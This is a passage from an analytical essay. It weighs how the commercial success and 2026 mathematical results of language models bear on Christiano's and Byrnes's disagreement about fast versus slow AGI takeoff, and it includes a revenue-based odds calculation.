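Yudkowsky never adopted the detour reply, so he did not switch to it. Critics have a better case that he used GPT-3 inconsistently in 2021, treating it as proof of sudden progress when that helped his argument and otherwise as shallow pattern-matching.

Byrnes changed his mind. In 2019 he thought it "not impossible" that a giant Transformer would become AGI, though he considered a design closer to the brain more likely to do so, and he had not offered language models as a test of takeoff. In 2025 he wrote that language models would never become AGI. He had published his doubts by July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so he cannot have invented them to explain away its success. Critics can fairly ask why he went from very low confidence to "never" while the models kept getting better. His reasons come mostly from his theory of the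 brain, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI that would test it.

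## How much it matters that the reply came late

The detour reply could be correct even if nobody gave it before GPT-3, so we still have to decide how much the steady progress of language models counts against a fast takeoff. Christiano and Byrnes argued about this directly in 2023, and Christiano tried to quantify it.

### Christiano's sum

Christiano looked at how much money general-purpose AI systems would earn before growth becomes explosive. Gradualists expected them to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. Fast-takeoff proponents expected less but had not said how much less, so Christiano supplied a range for them. He put the low end at $10 million a year, to allow for ten people in a basement, and the high end at $10 trillion, just short of the gradualist figure. He then gave takeoff a one-in-six chance of starting during each of the six tenfold steps between them.

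If revenue has reached R dollars a year and takeoff has not started, the share of the range already passed is (log₁₀ R − 7) ÷ 6. The fast view gave this outcome a probability of one minus that share, while the slow view treated it as practically certain. The odds therefore move towards slow takeoff by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − share) = 6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ R).

| Revenue per year | Share of the range passed | Shift in the odds towards slow takeoff |
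|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 3 to 2 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 to 1 |

Christiano guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion, which gives the first row. He expected it to reach $10 billion in another two or three years, if not faster. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of more than $20 billion a year, which gives a factor of 2.2, and the whole industry earns more than that in 2026. Because the scale is logarithmic, any total from $50 billion to $200 billion gives a factor between 2.6 and 3.5, so a factor of 3 is a reasonable estimate for 2026. Someone who was initially 90 percent sure of a fast takeoff (odds of 9 to 1) should now be 75 percent sure (odds of 3 to 1).

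The result also depends on the range. Christiano was willing to raise the upper end to $100 trillion, which makes seven steps and lowers the factor at $100 billion from 3 to about 2.3.

Until a fast takeoff happens, the calculation can only count against it, as Christiano accepted. If Alice thinks the world will end at a fixed time and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment before then, Bob's view becomes less likely relative to Alice's every minute that the world survives. Another participant pointed out that the same evidence also favours people who think AGI is impossible, since they didn't expect a takeoff by now either.

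### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes thought the calculation was invalid. He considered a fast takeoff probable, meaning that less than two years would pass between widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms basically work and a world transformed beyond recognition. But he did not count language models as early AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money they would make.

Byrnes compared it to the law of conservation of energy. A physicist can use the law to calculate how much energy a decaying tritium atom releases, but not tritium's half-life. It would be silly to claim that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to fault it when the answer turns out to be about 12 years. A physicist who wants the half-life uses other knowledge about atomic nuclei. Likewise, Byrnes would forecast AI revenue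 by looking at what the systems can do and how big the markets are. He objected to having Christiano's range attributed to him.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does restrict what other AI can do before AGI. If language models transform the world before anyone builds AGI, takeoff has been slow, and AGI may no longer be the most important thing to prepare for. A believer in fast takeoff must therefore expect the impact of other AI to stay below some level, perhaps $10 trillion a year. Some amount of revenue must count as evidence against that expectation, even if most of the change in belief comes between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

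The tritium comparison fails here because conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life, whereas a jump from modest impact to superintelligence requires the earlier impact to have been modest. However, the two men were partly arguing about different claims. Byrnes's definition of fast takeoff measures from when people learn how AGI algorithms work, so he could be right about the speed even if language models had already remade the economy.

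Christiano saw one realistic way to believe in a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems, which was to expect AGI so soon that other AI would have no time to become important. He said that if Byrnes thought brain-like AGI was probably less than ten years away, their disagreement was mostly about that timeline.

### Where language models would level off

Byrnes accepted the rejoinder. He expected AI to change the world less than the agricultural or industrial revolution did, unless it differed in important ways from the language models of the time, but he thought there was little evidence about this yet. Language models might become about as important as the internet or the car, which is enormous by ordinary standards.

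He saw two reasons to care whether takeoff is slow. People might see small failures that resemble the later catastrophic ones, and AGI might arrive in a world so different that today's preparations make no sense. He argued that neither follows if language models merely match the internet.

Christiano then asked how probable Byrnes considered each possible ceiling. He argued that if revenue of $10 billion or $100 billion was no evidence at all, Byrnes must have been certain that the ceiling was higher. He also asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion.

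Byrnes answered that everyone should have expected more than $1 billion, because the translation industry alone supposedly earned $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He admitted that he was guessing what people used to find obvious without checking what they had written. If he was right, Christiano's range should start at $1 billion and have four steps, and the odds do not change until revenue passes $1 billion. At $100 billion they have still changed by 2 to 1, so this objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

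Christiano didn't think it had been obvious that language models, which are trained to imitate people, could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. He had gone from 25 to 50 percent confidence that scaled-up deep learning would soon transform the world. He thought the evidence was at least four times as likely if this was true as if it was false. A factor of four raises 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3) to 57 percent (odds of 4 to 3), so he had moved slightly less than his own figures implied.

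Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by the models' abilities should change their mind, but he thought the revenue added no further evidence. He was mostly surprised that it was so low, less than companies spend on Linux support contracts. He had a point that treating revenue as separate evidence is double counting, since language models earn money because of what they can do. But revenue still helps to check whether impressive demonstrations lead to useful work.

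A third participant defended Yudkowsky, saying that he distinguishes a weak kind of mental work from a strong kind that leads to generality. On this account, high revenue might mean that the weak kind was worth more than Yudkowsky had thought, but the distinction could still be real. The participant also considered a factor of four too small to complain about, because someone very confident of a fast takeoff would remain so.

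Christiano replied that even a factor of two is significant, and about as much evidence as people usually get in messy subjects. Ten factors of two take a person from 99.9 percent confidence to 50 percent, so nobody can ignore a couple of them every few years. He also warned that someone could say "it's not real strong cognition" of each new achievement right up to the end. He asked for a list of tasks that language models could not do.

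The argument about ceilings depends on being able to tell which systems belong with language models. Scott Alexander has since suggested thinking of AI as a family tree. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists the main steps to today's models, from neural networks in the 1950s through the Transformer in 2017 to the 2024 models that reason in writing. An AGI could branch off at any of these points. The progress of today's chatbots is a fairly good guide to the progress of an AGI that shares everything with them up to 2017, but Byrnes has good reason to set their progress aside if the AGI shares only the neural networks of the 1950s.

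### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodation, which means being fitted to the fact afterwards. William Whewell gave successful predictions special weight, while John Stuart Mill thought they mainly impressed the uninformed.

Probability theory seems to support Mill. Bayes' rule compares how likely the evidence is under each theory, regardless of which came first. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Physicists still count this as strong support, because he had not adjusted the theory to produce the right number.

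Timing does matter in a case the philosopher Patrick Maher described in 1988. One person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then forecasts the hundredth. Another sees the 99 results, invents a theory that fits them, and makes the same forecast. We should trust the first person's forecast much more, because they apparently know something about the coin, while the second could have found a theory to fit any results. Knowing when somebody proposed a theory helps us tell whether they tailored it to the facts. For this reason, Yudkowsky himself had asked forecasters in 2021 to commit to their predictions beforehand.

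Suppose, for illustration, that in 2019 a fast-takeoff proponent would have given a 20 percent chance that language models would become widely useful well before AGI, and a gradualist would have given 80 percent. When the models do become useful, the odds shift by a factor of four in the gradualist's favor. The proponent can then adopt the detour reply, which makes fast takeoff fully compatible with what happened, but the shift remains because the proponent would have called this outcome unlikely in 2019. The odds would not have shifted if the proponent had already given the detour an 80 percent chance.

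Since nobody wrote such numbers down, we have to estimate them from other statements. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be this good at language so early, which suggests their number would have been low. They should therefore accept a fair part of Christiano's shift, whether or not language models are a detour.

Byrnes is in a better position because his doubts of July 2020 came mainly from a theory of the brain. He did not mention takeoff, so he was not tailoring the theory to save a prediction about it. In that respect he resembles Einstein. But when he raised those doubts, he did not predict that language models would become useful, so their success before 2023 does not support his theory. The late date matters much less for later developments, because in 2023 he told Christiano what he expected language models to do next.

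### Byrnes's expectations and the proofs of 2026

After thinking about it for about a week, Byrnes gave Christiano his main conclusions but kept most of the details private. He expected language models to level off where they "mainly assist rather than replace smart humans". He thought they would be very good at combining concepts that people already had, but much worse at inventing useful new concepts, learning them permanently and repeatedly building on them. He allowed that they could do this "a little bit", and said he could be completely wrong.

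He also expected future systems that combined language models with other parts and behaved more like agents. The coding agents of 2026 fit that prediction well.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above zero. According to MAA's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*, the number theorist Will Sawin then showed that ε can be larger than 0.014. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician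 Daniel Litt, who called the disproof the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself.

More results followed. OpenAI gave a later model ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade, and it solved them for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to an account quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

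In mathematics, Byrnes's expectation that language models would mainly assist people has done badly. Claude was not assisting an expert, because Sumner was not one. METR cautions that generic instructions can hide the expertise people used to choose the problems, train the model and verify its solutions. That is a good reason not to say that AI has replaced mathematicians, whose work includes deciding which questions are worth asking. But their work also includes finding proofs, and people had failed to find this one for generations.

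The expectation looked better in the wider economy, at least until recently. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI had produced little economic value outside programming because the models lacked the necessary abilities. Others blamed firms' slowness to adopt new technology. Patel cited Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants quickly find a place in the economy. An AI that could really replace them should be able to do the same. The argument is sensible, but Patel made it before the coding agents of early 2026.

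### Did the models invent new concepts?

The evidence on concepts is more favourable to Byrnes. The MAA columnist thought the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture with ideas that mathematicians had already explored. It had started from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and, with considerable effort, applied known methods until it found a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who studied the result, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed". Several of the experts also said that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample.

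This is close to the recombining of existing concepts that Byrnes described in 2023. But he had not said that recombination would be enough to settle famous problems, and few readers of his comments would have guessed that it would be.

Other results fit his expectation less well. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that an AI-generated paper on a different Erdős problem had revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit. He said this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the problem, though he also saw hints of the connection in earlier work. Another sceptic about language models proposed a stricter standard, under which mathematicians would have to take many concepts directly from the models' reasoning and use them in further theory, and said this would be surprising and alarming. The test is useful because historians of mathematics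 can check it, but it takes years to apply.

It can also be hard to tell where an idea came from. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow, that a rival team had also been working on. In a statement that Willison reproduces, OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the rivals' work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the rivals' use of its products had helped improve its models, but it considered this unlikely and said the proofs differed significantly.

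### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes gave his fullest defence of the point about concepts in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), two months before the unit distance result. In his example, a Transformer watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps and learns to predict that program's moves. Engineers then freeze the Transformer's parameters and let it play. Byrnes expects it to copy the kind of play it has seen, but not to keep improving as the original program would, because that program improves by changing its own parameters.

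He also proposed an experiment. Engineers would train a language model on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then give it textbooks on the subject to read, without further training, and ask it questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail, for the following reason:

1. Linear algebra consists of concepts that depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, for example.
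2. A language model passes the text through a fixed number of layers each time it chooses the next piece.
3. If none of these concepts are in its parameters, it has to work them all out again within those layers.
4. Notes don't solve the problem, because the model has to understand its own notes in the same way as the textbook.

A person who studied the books for months would change the connections in her brain, so that she could eventually read a sentence about eigenvectors without starting from the beginning.

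One reader of the post disagreed with the fourth step, arguing that a model can do some thinking, write down the result in a form that its early layers can easily process, and start the next round from there. The reader thought reward-based training could teach it to write such explanations and to look for a better one when it is confused. The reader conceded that this might be messy and inefficient, but argued that human progress in linear algebra was too. The reader also doubted that automating AI research requires learning on this scale, since models have already learned the relevant fields in training. If so, Byrnes could be wrong about what language models will lead to even if he is right about linear algebra.

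Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes offered indirect evidence instead, including that mathematicians "seem to agree" that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. He made that claim in March, before most of the famous proofs, so it needs checking again.

He had made a similar point a month earlier in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, saying that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything people have written down. Liron objected that novelty no longer seemed much of a barrier, because the models could already program almost anything. Byrnes answered that there is so much code online that most programming resembles something in the training data. That may well be true, but it also means a model can be extremely useful without being original.

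In June 2026, after the unit distance result, Byrnes added a note to his main 2023 post on the limits of language models. He basically stood by the post, except for the word "plateau", and extended his comparison with chess programs. If half the questions in a test are about chess and half are about sport, a chess program will never score more than about 50 percent, however good it gets at chess. On this view, the proofs are more like improvement at chess than progress on the sport questions. But a mathematician may fairly ask why the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis should be so separate from the ability to develop new theories.

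Byrnes still applies the term "language model" to models trained with rewards, and in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026) he still counts today's models as mostly imitators. So he has not redefined the term to avoid the evidence, and the proofs are achievements of the kind of system he is sceptical about.

Byrnes also makes a prediction more directly relevant to takeoff, that language models will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He thinks they will help with it as programming tools and online archives do, without greatly multiplying the number of good researchers. This could prove wrong within a few years, and it would be a more serious failure than his expectation about assistance, because the next kind of AI might then develop from language models. But Byrnes has never published a complete case that language models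 cannot become superintelligent, and he says he does not plan to.
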